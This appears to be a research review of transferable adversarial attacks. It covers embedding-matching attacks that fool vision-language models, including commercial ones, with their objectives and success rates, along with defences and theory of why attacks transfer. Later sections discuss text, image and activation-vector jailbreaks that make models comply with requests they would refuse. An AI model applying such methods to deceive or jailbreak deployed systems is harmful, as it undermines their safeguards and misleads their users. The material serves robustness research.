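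Jones and colleagues report that a network's similarity to every other network increases with its robustness, whereas Springer and colleagues found that similarity peaks and then falls as robustness increases. The difference may come from how much each pixel was allowed to change. Jones and colleagues set no limit, which makes it easier to match a robust network, while Springer and colleagues allowed each pixel's value to change by at most 16.

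In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) independently proposed much the same measure and reached a similar result on CIFAR-10. ResNet18 and ResNet34 shared many invariances after ordinary training, and adversarial training led ResNets and VGG networks to share many too. Two ResNet18 networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100, shared more invariances in their early layers than in later ones, and adversarial training increased the similarity at every layer.

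*Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) measures how similar 69 architectures are by how well attacks transfer between them. Among these ordinary networks, changing the architecture affected the similarity score more than changing the random starting weights or the training settings did.

### Retests on other data and with other measures

In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested whether Jones and colleagues' result depends on CKA or on ImageNet. They added three measures. One finds the rotation that best aligns two representations, one counts how many of each image's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, and one compares the overall shape, or topology, of the two sets of points. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

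On the full ImageNet, all four measures rose with robustness, so the result is not specific to CKA. On the two other datasets, only the nearest-neighbour measure changed significantly with robustness when the inputs were ordinary photographs. Similarity on matched images rose with robustness on all three datasets, which makes it the most general part of Jones and colleagues' finding, but also the part most affected by whether matched images visibly resemble their guides.

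Klabunde and colleagues then compared the networks' predictions and found that robust networks agreed with each other less often than ordinary networks did on ordinary photographs. Lower accuracy may explain some of this, since networks that make more mistakes have more ways to disagree. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.8% without adversarial training to 62.8% with a robustness parameter of 3. Agreement was still well below the highest level that the accuracies allowed. But it rose with robustness when measured as a share of the range between the lowest and highest possible agreement.

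Differences between the networks' representations did not explain why they labelled some photographs differently. For the most robust ImageNet networks, three of the four similarity measures were higher for photographs that two networks labelled differently than for those they labelled the same. The fourth, based on nearest neighbours, was lower for photographs labelled differently, but the typical difference was less than one neighbour in ten.

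Klabunde and colleagues therefore replaced each robust network's readout with a new one trained on the finished representation. The new readouts were less accurate, which would normally reduce agreement, yet most pairs agreed more often than either the original robust networks or the ordinary ones. The exceptions were pairs that included ResNet18, whose new readout performed poorly. A likely reason for the higher agreement is that a network's early layers settle before its late ones, so the original readouts did much of their learning while the networks' representations were still different. Two networks can thus represent photographs in much the same way and still disagree about the labels.

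## 2023–2026: Matching image embeddings to fool vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer. In LLaVA, an open model often used in these tests, an image encoder turns the image into vectors, a small connecting network converts them into the form a language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer. LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*). CLIP's encoder produces a vector for each patch of the image and a global embedding that summarises the whole image.

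The language model receives the picture only as the encoder's vectors. Suppose an attacker altered a photograph of a dog until all its vectors were the same as those for a photograph of a market. The language model would then describe the dog as a market and answer any other question as if the picture showed the market. The attacker would not need to know the question or compute anything from the answer. In practice the vectors match only partly, and the attacker usually has to compute the match on a different encoder from the victim's.

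### AttackVLM: matching a sentence or a picture

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, start from a sentence c that they want the victim's answer to resemble. Their method, AttackVLM, has two versions. With φ as the image encoder and ψ as the text encoder, the objectives are:

- Image to text: maximise φ(x′) · ψ(c).
- Image to image: maximise φ(x′) · φ(g), where the guide image g is a picture that an image generator made from the sentence.

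The perturbation budget is 8 out of 255. For embeddings of length 1, ‖φ(x′) − φ(g)‖² = 2 − 2φ(x′) · φ(g), so maximizing the dot product minimizes the distance. The image-to-image version therefore applies Sabour and colleagues' 2015 objective to an encoder's embedding.

Zhao and colleagues used CLIP and BLIP, another image-text model, as surrogates. They did not count successes. Instead, they measured how similar each victim's answer was to the target sentence, using five CLIP text encoders. The averages were:

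| Victim | Unaltered image | Image to text | Image to image |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 |

The first column is the baseline, since the unaltered images are unrelated to the target sentences. Matching a picture's embedding worked better than matching the sentence's embedding on every victim model, but neither had much effect on LLaVA. BLIP and BLIP-2 have identical image-to-text scores for all five text encoders, so one set may be a copying error.

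On the surrogate itself, the order was reversed. In one CLIP encoder, image-to-image attacks reached a similarity of 0.302 with the target sentences, close to the 0.313 that the generated pictures averaged with their own sentences. Image-to-text attacks reached 0.570, far above both. Zhao and colleagues suspect that matching the sentence directly overfits the surrogate.

### M-Attack: random crops and three encoders

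*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined why such attacks failed on commercial models. The failed perturbations were spread almost evenly over the image and contained no clear detail. In 45% to 76% of failures on Gemini 2.0 and 6% to 21% of failures on GPT-4o, depending on the attack, the model gave a vague description, using words like "blurry" or "abstract".

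Their method, M-Attack, repeats these steps 300 times:

1. Cut a random crop covering between half and all of the altered image, and enlarge it to full size.
2. Compute the crop's embedding in three CLIP encoders, which divide images into patches of 14, 16 and 32 pixels.
3. Change the pixels to increase the average cosine similarity between these embeddings and those of the guide image, within a budget of 16.

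For encoders φ₁ to φ₃, the objective at each step is:

maximise (1/3) Σⱼ cos(φⱼ(crop of x′), φⱼ(g))

Cropping the altered image matters because the perturbation then has to work when part of the image is missing. Cropping the guide image as well makes little difference. Recognisable details of the guide build up in the perturbation, especially near the centre, where the crops overlap most. Random rotations and shifts also helped, but random colour changes helped much less.

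Without cropping, the altered image reached the highest similarity to the guide in the surrogate models but had the lowest success rate on the victim models.

Li and colleagues had the victim model describe both the altered image and the guide image, and a language model rated the descriptions' similarity from 0 to 1. They counted any score above 0.3 as a success. On 100 images, M-Attack's success rate was 95% against GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 94% against o1, 78% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, 37% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 29% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

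This threshold is lenient. Li and colleagues also labelled each guide image with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o's descriptions matched at least one keyword for 82% of images, but every keyword for only 13%.

### FOA-Attack: matching the patches as well

The global embedding leaves out much of the detail in the patch vectors. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, therefore match both. Their FOA-Attack groups each image's patch vectors into a few clusters and, for each encoder, minimises:

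1 − cos(φ(x′), φ(g)) + 0.2 Σ C_ab π_ab

C_ab measures the mismatch between cluster a in the altered image and cluster b in the guide, as 1 minus their cosine similarity. π_ab is the share of a that the method assigns to b. The method chooses these shares by optimal transport, which minimizes the sum of π_ab C_ab while using every cluster fully.

Suppose each image has two clusters. Matching them in order gives distances of 0.9 and 0.8, while matching them crosswise gives 0.2 and 0.3. Optimal transport selects the crosswise matching because its total is 0.5 instead of 1.7. The attack can therefore reproduce the guide's local content without putting it in the same place.

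FOA-Attack uses the same three CLIP encoders as M-Attack, but gives less weight to an encoder whose loss is already falling quickly. Jia and colleagues also raised the threshold for success to 0.5 and used 1,000 images:

| Victim | M-Attack | FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (open) | 68.3% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (open) | 52.6% | 70.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B (open) | 21.3% | 35.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 75.1% |
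| GPT-4.1 | 60.8% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 44.8% | 53.4% |
| Claude 3.7 | 8.9% | 15.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 6.0% | 11.9% |

Under these rules, M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o is 60.3%, not 95%.

Part of FOA-Attack's advantage may come from retrying failed attacks with five clusters instead of three. In a test on 100 images, M-Attack fooled GPT-4o on 73%, FOA-Attack without retries on 76%, and FOA-Attack with retries on 81%.

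The results for AttackVLM are hard to reconcile. With the largest of the three CLIP encoders, it fooled GPT-4o on 2% of images in Li and colleagues' tests and 39.7% in Jia and colleagues' tests, even though Jia and colleagues used a stricter threshold. Some of the apparent progress since 2023 may therefore depend on how each team ran AttackVLM.

### Fifteen models and the same image pairs

The comparison by Yuan, Mao and colleagues in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (May 2026) avoids most of these problems. They ran the four strongest attacks on the same 1,000 pairs of source and guide images, with the same three surrogates, a budget of 16, 300 steps and a threshold of 0.5. They ran the four older attacks, including AttackVLM, on only the first 100 pairs.

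Their own method, FRA-Attack, keeps the match between global embeddings but changes how the attack handles the patches. It treats an image's P patch vectors e₀, e₁, … as a sequence and computes:

F_k = Σₙ eₙ cos[(π/P)(n + ½)k]

The k = 0 component is the sum of all the patch vectors. Components with a high k depend on how the vectors differ from one patch to the next. FRA-Attack picks the strongest high-k components in each image and matches them by optimal transport.

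It also filters the gradient before each step, because Yuan and colleagues believe the gradient's finest patterns are specific to the surrogate. The filter multiplies each pattern by (1 − d)^1.5, where d runs from 0 for uniform brightness to 1 for the finest detail. A pattern at d = 0.5 keeps 35% of its strength, and one at d = 0.9 keeps 3%.

The table includes M-Attack-V2, an improved version of M-Attack, which Yuan and colleagues ran without its usual set of extra guide images.

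| Victim | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | FRA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 23.4% | 27.3% | 37.9% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.2% | 51.3% | 64.5% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.8% | 30.9% | 47.5% | 50.8% |
| GLM-4.6V (open) | 62.2% | 67.7% | 77.9% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (open) | 52.6% | 58.2% | 69.6% | 77.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B (open) | 36.8% | 41.7% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B (open) | 18.9% | 22.1% | 30.2% | 28.0% |

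The ranking of developers by how easily their models are fooled has reversed since 2025. FOA-Attack fooled GPT-4o on 75.1% of images but GPT-5.4 on only 27.3%, while its success rate on Claude models rose from 11.9% for Claude 3.5 to 51.3% for Opus 4.6. The two studies behind these figures used the same surrogates, budget and threshold. The most likely explanation is that the developers changed how their models process images, so a success rate measured on one version of a model is a poor guide to the next.

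Gemma's success rates may be too high. The four older attacks succeeded on 9% to 16% of images for Gemma, but on 0% to 2% for every other model. Gemma's descriptions may be similar enough to each other that some pass the threshold without a successful attack.

Letting the models reason before answering did little to protect them. FRA-Attack's success rate was 46.1% on the reasoning version of GPT-5.4 and 74.0% on the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.6, each within three percentage points of its rate on the ordinary version. If the attack has already corrupted the image vectors, more reasoning can't recover the original image.

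Using several encoders matters much more. With only one CLIP encoder as the surrogate, FRA-Attack's success rate fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% on Gemini 3 Flash. A perturbation that matches the guide in one encoder often relies on that encoder's peculiarities, as Springer and colleagues had found for ordinary classifiers. Requiring a match in three encoders rules out many such perturbations.

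The evidence for the frequency explanation is weaker. On Claude Opus 4.6, removing the gradient filter still left FRA-Attack with a success rate of 72.7%, and removing the high-k components left it with 74.0%, so either feature alone provides most of the improvement. On Gemini 3 Flash, removing the filter raised the success rate to 53.1%.

### Tests on later models

In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (September 2026), Nie, Zhang and colleagues reported much higher success rates with the same three surrogates. Their O-Attack fooled GPT-5.4 on 77.2% of images, Claude 4.6 on 81.6% and Gemini 3.1 on 80.9%. In the same tests, M-Attack reached 29.1%, 42.8% and 38.2%. These rates are fairly close to Yuan and colleagues' results for M-Attack, so easier conditions probably don't explain most of O-Attack's gain.

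O-Attack matches several of the surrogates' late layers instead of only the last, and uses both the guide image and captions of it. It also penalises perturbations that work much better on one surrogate than on another. Nie and colleagues chose late layers after using CKA to compare the last five layers of two CLIP encoders with those of the encoders in LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL-3.5. The most similar pairs of layers were not the final ones, which fits the earlier finding that attacks on a classifier's inner layers often transfer better than attacks on its output. Nie and colleagues could compare layers only for open models.

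The following month, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) published a successor to FOA-Attack in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. The new attack allows clusters with no good counterpart to stay partly unmatched, and varies the image's brightness and colour balance during the attack. In their tests, it outperformed earlier transfer attacks on open and closed models.

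### What success on a closed model implies

A successful attack on a closed model is more informative than a classifier's wrong label, because the model could describe the image in any words and weak attacks almost never produce the guide image's content by chance. If the model describes a market when the photograph shows a dog, something in its processing must respond to the faint perturbation much as it responds to an image of a market. The attacker computed that perturbation using only CLIP encoders, so the model and CLIP share some sensitivity.

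The reason for this shared sensitivity is unclear, because the developers do not publish how their models process images. A closed model might contain a CLIP encoder, or one trained on much the same data. In either case, its vulnerability would not be evidence that separately developed encoders learn the same features. The open models that Yuan and colleagues attacked provide slightly better evidence, because some use encoders from two other families, SigLIP and AIMv2. FRA-Attack fooled most of the open models on more than half the images. But, like CLIP, these encoders learned from images paired with text.

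The perturbation may also depict the guide. M-Attack works by adding recognisable details to the image, so a victim model may be describing a faint picture that is really there, as any competent vision system might, whatever its representations are like. Zhao and colleagues found no such content in AttackVLM's perturbations, but that attack transfers much less well. Asking people to describe the perturbation alone, with its contrast increased, would help distinguish the two explanations.

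The victim model's answer also can't show which layer matched, or how closely. A failed attack is even harder to interpret, since the service may have resized or compressed the image before encoding it.

Attacks on models whose training is known provide clearer evidence. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, computed universal perturbations on a single CLIP model and tested them on 85 models across four image datasets. The perturbations made classifiers give a chosen label to as many as 85.1% of ImageNet images. Many image classifiers were never trained on captions, so what they share with CLIP can't all come from training on text.

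### The modality gap and the limits of cosine similarity

CLIP's training brings an image and its caption closer together than mismatched pairs, but images and texts still occupy separate regions of the embedding space, a separation called the modality gap. For example, Zhao and colleagues found that even an image generated from a sentence had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to that sentence. An attack that pushes this similarity much higher moves the image's embedding outside the region that ordinary images occupy.

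In November 2026, Sawai and Zhou (2026), in *GapAttack*, tested whether this matters. They subtract the average image embedding from the average text embedding and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction ĝ from images towards texts. For a target text with embedding t, the attack is:

maximise φ(x′) · t + λ(t − φ(x′)) · ĝ

The target doesn't change during the attack, so t · ĝ is a constant, and the objective is equivalent to maximising:

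φ(x′) · (t − λĝ)

GapAttack therefore works like ordinary matching, except that its target is the text's embedding shifted towards the image embeddings. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for modality (positive for text) and one for content, and the text's embedding is (0.8, 0.6). With λ = 0.5, the shifted target is (0.3, 0.6), which becomes (0.45, 0.89) when scaled to length 1. Its cosine similarity to the text's embedding is only 0.89, but its content value has risen from 0.6 to 0.89.

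Sawai and Zhou attacked 350 ImageNet photographs using the weights of the victim's CLIP encoder. The targets were texts such as "A photo of a" followed by a randomly chosen wrong class. They gave the altered embeddings to two caption generators. An attack succeeded if the target was among the ten classes, out of 1,000, closest to the caption. About 2% of unaltered images met this criterion.

| Objective | Classification | First captioner | Second captioner |
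|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity only | 100% | 44.0% | 55.7% |
| With a random direction in place of ĝ | 99.7% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| GapAttack | 100% | 57.4% | 64.9% |

These rates are for the level of cosine similarity that worked best for each attack. An attack on a classifier succeeds if the embedding is more similar to the target than to any other class, so classification results can't distinguish the three attacks. A caption generator uses the whole embedding. An embedding with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the target is at a 60-degree angle to it but can lie anywhere on a cone around it, and captioners respond differently to different parts of that cone.

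On ImageBind, an encoder for images, text, sound and other kinds of data, the ordinary attack's captioning success rose from 44% to 48% when the similarity increased from 0.5 to 0.6, but fell to 45% when it reached 0.7.

Sawai and Zhou also tried a captioner trained on text embeddings. It produced the target for 72.0% of attacked images on the image side of the gap, but only 57.4% on the text side. Training captioners on image embeddings therefore can't fully explain why attacks succeed more often on the image side.

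The benefit also depends on the task. When ImageBind's embeddings served as queries in an image search, GapAttack did better than ordinary matching at three of nine levels of similarity and worse at five. GapAttack's budget of 32 is also twice M-Attack's. Sawai and Zhou did not test whether it transfers to unknown encoders. M-Attack and FOA-Attack avoid this mismatch because they match one image to another, but Li and colleagues' result without cropping shows that a higher cosine similarity can make those attacks less effective too.

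### Encoders trained to keep their embeddings stable

A developer can defend a vision-language model by making its encoder harder to move. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues proposed such a method, FARE, in *Robust CLIP* (2024). It starts with a copy of CLIP's image encoder and adjusts the weights to solve:

minimise the average over images of [ max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² over all δ within the budget ]

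Here φ₀ is the original encoder, which stays fixed. The inner maximisation is a feature-disrupting attack, which the new encoder learns to resist. The method needs no labels. The new embeddings stay close to the old ones, so a developer can put the robust encoder into an existing vision-language model without retraining the language model.

Malik and colleagues measured the downside in 2026 by comparing different encoders inside LLaVA. They attacked the system's output with full access to its weights, so the results show general robustness, not resistance to M-Attack in particular. The table shows CIDEr scores for captions of COCO photographs, and accuracy on questions about text in images. The attacked columns show results under their strongest attack, with a budget of 8.

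| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.30 | 1.63 | 42.86% | 0% |
| FARE | 108.69 | 17.91 | 31.0% | 5.66% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.31 | 53.14 | 38.98% | 16.44% |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 122.66 | 57.23 | 42.26% | 17.76% |

FARE lowers the clean caption score by about a tenth and accuracy on the questions by more than a quarter. Its protection also depends on the attack. Its caption score was 17.91 under the stronger attack and 48.55 under a weaker one with the same budget. Malik and colleagues retrained FARE for larger images, so the original encoder might give somewhat different results.

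The AdvXLCLIP encoders were trained adversarially from the start, on a very large collection of images and captions. They are much more robust than FARE and lose little or no accuracy when captioning clean images. Malik and colleagues attribute FARE's weakness to the requirement that it stay close to CLIP's original embeddings. But FARE's adversarial training used only ImageNet, so the difference in training data could explain much of the gap. AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the CLIP encoder, so size can't be the main reason for its advantage.

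Malik and colleagues also ran attacks meant to make the model produce a chosen caption, using 25 photographs with three target captions each. Almost all of the attacks succeeded with the original CLIP encoder. FARE blocked some at a budget of 4 but few at 8, while LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L resisted most of the attacks at both budgets.

Adding random noise to the image before encoding it defended ordinary CLIP surprisingly well, even against an attacker who expected noise, though not against one who could adapt fully to the defence. The noise raised the average cosine similarity between the features of clean and attacked images from 0.53 to 0.71. The attacked image's features therefore depend on a precise pattern of pixels, and disturbing that pattern moves them partway back to those of the clean image. With the robust encoder, the similarity was about 0.95 with or without noise.

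## 2025–2026: Why some internal attacks transfer and others do not

Attacks that target a middle layer, such as the Intermediate Level Attack, often fool networks the attacker has never seen. In October 2025, however, Gupta and colleagues reported that "representation-space attacks" do not transfer unless the two models' representations are geometrically aligned. These results are compatible because they concern different attacks. The Intermediate Level Attack changes pixels, so the victim network computes its own activations from the altered image. Gupta and colleagues perturb activations directly, so the victim's later layers have to process a perturbation designed for another network's units.

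### Two networks that compute the same function

Gupta and colleagues explain the difference with a pair of networks that give the same output for every image but represent the images differently. The first network's output is w · φ(x). The second transforms the representation with an invertible matrix, and its readout compensates:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x)  and  w̃ = Qᵀw

The two changes cancel, so w̃ · φ̃(x) = w · φ(x) for every image, altered or not. A pixel attack therefore has the same effect on both networks, whichever layer the attacker used to compute it.

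Adding a vector δ to the activations changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w̃ · δ. If Q is a rotation, the two readouts have the same length but point in different directions. The most damaging vector of a given length lies along w, and the fraction of its effect that carries over to the second network is:

(w̃ · w) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two readouts.

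In the earlier two-activation example, the readout (1, −1) gives the source image (3, 1) a score of 2, and adding (−1.1, 1.1) lowers the score to −0.2, which changes the label. Rotating the source and the readout by 90 degrees turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). The source becomes (−1, 3), the readout becomes (1, 1), and the score is still 2. Adding the same attack vector still lowers the first activation by 1.1 and raises the second by 1.1, but the new readout sums the two activations, so the changes cancel and the score stays at 2, as expected from cos 90° = 0.

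With many activations, almost any random rotation gives nearly this result. For H activations, cos θ averages zero, and its average absolute value is about √(2/(πH)). ResNet-18 has 512 activations before its readout, so this value is about 0.035. A vector that shifts the first network's score by 2.2 would typically shift the second's by about 0.08, and half the time the shift would be in the wrong direction. The chance that the second score shifts at least a fifth as much as the first, in either direction, is below one in 10,000.

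The chance that a large fraction survives falls exponentially with the number of activations, but the average fraction falls more slowly, halving when the number of activations quadruples. Gupta and colleagues describe the effect as falling exponentially, which is true of the chance but not of the average.

A random rotation is also an extreme assumption, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ in other ways. A ReLU layer's activations can't be rotated freely because they are never negative, and the rotated source image above has an activation of −1. But two networks can have the same units in a different order, which is enough to make the attack fail. Swapping the two units in the example turns the readout into (−1, 1), and the vector that lowered the score by 2.2 now raises it by 2.2. If the units are in random order, the attack's average effect comes only from the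 part of the vector that moves all units equally.

### Matching losses under rotation and stretching

Rotation does not affect a feature-matching attack on the pixels. The attack depends on the distance between two representations, and rotation preserves distances:

‖φ̃(x′) − φ̃(g)‖ = ‖Q⁻¹(φ(x′) − φ(g))‖ = ‖φ(x′) − φ(g)‖

Every candidate image therefore has the same loss in both networks, so the attack takes the same steps and produces the same feature adversary. Rotation also preserves the Intermediate Level Attack's projection loss, which is a dot product between two changes in activations.

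A general linear map can stretch some directions more than others, and then the distances change. Suppose the second network triples the first activation and its readout divides that activation by three. The table compares two candidate images, P and R, with the guide image:

| Image | First network | Distance to guide | Second network | Distance to guide | Score in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
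| Guide | (0, 4) | 0 | (0, 4) | 0 | −4 |
| P | (2, 4) | 2 | (6, 4) | 6 | −2 |
| R | (0, 1) | 3 | (0, 1) | 3 | −1 |

An attacker working on the first network would choose P, and one working on the second would choose R. Either image fools both networks, because the two networks produce identical scores, but the closeness of the match differs between them. This complicates cross-network matching tests like the one by Springer and colleagues, because a poor match in the second network could mean that it uses different features or that it uses the same features at different scales. An exact match would remain exact under any linear map, but attacks with a pixel budget rarely achieve one.

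### Ten networks that differ only in their random seed

To test the idea on real classifiers, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy. The networks differed only in their random seed. The team took 20 images of one class and looked for a single perturbation that would make a network assign all of them to another chosen class. The perturbation either changed the pixels or was a vector added to the activations at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9. They computed each perturbation on one, three, five or seven networks together, then tested it on networks they had not used to compute it.

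The pixel perturbations worked about as well on the new networks as on the original ones, or slightly less well. The activation vectors worked on the networks they were made for but mostly failed on the others. Larger vectors did more damage to the original networks but transferred no better.

Using more networks to compute the vector didn't help either, although using several encoders had greatly strengthened the embedding attacks on closed models. The rotation argument may explain why. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, seven unrelated readouts are nearly perpendicular to each other, so an attacker can add one vector for each readout and get a sum that works on all seven networks. That sum is still nearly perpendicular to the readout of an eighth network.

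Vectors added at layer 1 sometimes partly transferred. Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because the networks' representations have not diverged much at that depth. Another possible reason is that early activations keep the image's layout. A vector added there can act like noise laid over the image, which may disturb later layers even if it reaches the wrong filters.

The comparison between pixels and activations is somewhat uneven. Gupta and colleagues used the same limits for both, from 0.25 to 1.0 per value. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, the smallest limit is 64 brightness levels out of 255, four times the largest limit in most of this literature. A pattern that strong could contain a visible picture of the target class, which any classifier might recognise. That might be why the pixel attacks succeeded, though it has no bearing on the failure of the activation vectors.

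The experiment also doesn't show that the vectors fail to transfer because of rotation or reordering. A more direct test would be to estimate a map from one network's activations to another's, apply it to the vectors, and check whether the attack then works on the second network.

### Language models and their fine-tuned relatives

Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. A language model turns each piece of text into a vector before processing it, so an attacker can either add text to a request or insert vectors directly. Earlier work had shown that added text can make several models comply with requests they would normally refuse. Gupta and colleagues optimised 80 vectors on one model, then inserted them into independently developed models of the same width. The vectors had little effect on most of these other models. Success on the original model varied a lot from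 run to run, which limits the conclusions.

The vectors did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues trained one small model further on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 models including the original. Vectors made on one model often worked just as well on the others. All 13 started from the same weights, so a given unit probably still had much the same role in each of them.

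### Images given to vision-language models

Two teams reported in 2024 that image "jailbreaks", altered pictures that make a vision-language model comply with requests it should refuse, do not transfer between such models. Gupta and colleagues wanted to explain this, and expected text attacks to transfer because they count text, not images, as such a model's data. They optimised added text on two of 16 related models at a time and tested it on the other 14. Success on those 14 ranged from 0% to 100%, and was often higher when a model shared its underlying language model with one of the two used for the attack.

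Gupta and colleagues then looked for where the image attacks fail. They skipped the image encoder and the projector, the small network that connects the encoder to the language model. Instead, they optimised the vectors that enter the language model, and these attacks transferred.

The paper's measurements don't support the explanation of this result in its abstract, which is that the models' representations are sufficiently aligned just after the projector. No two models represented the same images similarly there. Models that shared a language model represented them similarly only at that language model's final layer.

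This is because the effect of the activation vector, w̃ · δ, depends on how the later layers respond, not on how the model represents ordinary images. Two vision-language models built on the same language model can respond similarly to an inserted vector even if their projectors map the same photograph to different activations. For the attack to transfer, the layers after it have to be alike, and similar representations of photographs don't prove that they are.

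Many of the embedding attacks on closed models transferred even though they changed only pixels, so the failure of image jailbreaks does not extend to all image attacks. Gupta and colleagues point out that the transferable image attacks they know of are less demanding. Some put readable content into the picture, some aim only for offensive output, and some work on one request at a time, whereas the failed jailbreaks had to work on any request. The researchers could not determine which of these differences matters most.

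### Attacks as interference between features

The rotation argument explains why activation vectors fail to transfer, but it assumes that the two networks compute the same function. Separately trained networks do not, so the argument cannot explain why pixel attacks often transfer between them. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, whose first version also dates from October 2025. They treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations. A layer with d activations can have at most d perpendicular directions, so if a network represents more than d features there, some of their directions must overlap. This arrangement is called superposition.

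To read off feature j, the network takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction vⱼ. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i and every direction has length 1, the result is:

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i

The sum, called interference, is usually small for natural images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate combinations of features that natural images never produce.

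For example, suppose a network has two activations and three classes, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The correct class is the one with the most evidence in the input. An input with evidence of 1.0, 0.8 and 0 has the representation (1, 0.8), and the network's scores are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.04, so it correctly chooses the first class. If an attacker adds 0.2 of evidence for the third class, the representation becomes (0.88, 0.96). The scores are now 0.88, 0.96 and 0.24, so the network chooses the second class, although the first still has the most evidence. If the network had three activations and perpendicular directions, the extra evidence would have raised the third score to 0.2 and left the other two unchanged.

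Stevinson and colleagues built an artificial task in which they can recompute the correct answer after every attack. They trained small linear networks that encode the evidence for many classes in a smaller number of activations. They could calculate the best attack in advance from the directions that encode this evidence, and gradient steps found attacks very close to it (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97). When a network had one activation for each class, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

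They also varied how the inputs occur together, in networks with seven classes and two activations. For each condition, they compared 45 pairs of networks with different random seeds:

| Training data | Arrangement of the features | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs independent | Varies freely between networks | 5% |
| Inputs occur in pairs | Partly fixed | 33% |
| Neighbouring classes occur together, in a circle | Nearly identical, apart from rotation | 98% |

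When features often occur together, networks tend to give them directions that interfere less with each other. Strong correlations in the data therefore force separately trained networks into nearly the same arrangement. One network may be a rotated version of another, but rotation doesn't change the angles between features, and Stevinson and colleagues prove that the best attack on the input therefore stays the same. This agrees with Gupta and colleagues' result for pixel attacks, and it shows that a change in the angles between features does stop these attacks from transferring.

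### How much interference explains in image classifiers

The transfer rates of 98%, 33% and 5% come only from the artificial task. For photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the readout. They used the overlaps between the readout's class directions to predict how moving an image from one class to another would affect the other classes' scores, then compared these predictions with the effects of real attacks. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two activations and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 activations to 0.34 with 100.

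Part of this pattern is unavoidable. Each class score is a fixed combination of the narrow layer's activations, so with two activations, two numbers determine the effects on all ten scores. This leaves few ways for two sets of effects to differ if both favour the target class over the original one. The network with two activations was also a poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy compared with 89.3% for the one with ten.

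The low correlations for wider layers suggest that overlap between class directions explains little about attacks when a network has room for every class. But a wide layer may use only a few of its dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues removed the narrow layer and increased weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. As the penalty grew, the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

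Stevinson and colleagues' result on how networks arrange classes is more useful for explaining transfer. The patterns of overlap between classes correlated at 0.80 to 0.99 across networks with different seeds. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, had similar directions. If attacks exploit those overlaps, they should often transfer. They claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, and accept that other causes may matter more in some networks.

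### Neurons with one main job

Two findings from late 2026 might seem to undermine this account. Nick Cammarata (2026), of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most individual neurons are understandable, and estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function if positive and negative activations count separately. Anthropic (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

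These findings concern single units, but interference depends on the angles between directions, and a network whose units each have one job can still have overlapping directions. Each of the 12 layers in Stevinson and colleagues' vision transformer has 1,536 hidden units, which all add their output to a shared representation of 384 numbers. Even if every unit had exactly one job, the 18,432 output directions could not all be perpendicular in 384 dimensions. Similarly, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computes 1,000 class scores from 512 activations, so the weight vectors for the classes cannot all be perpendicular, whatever each activation responds to.

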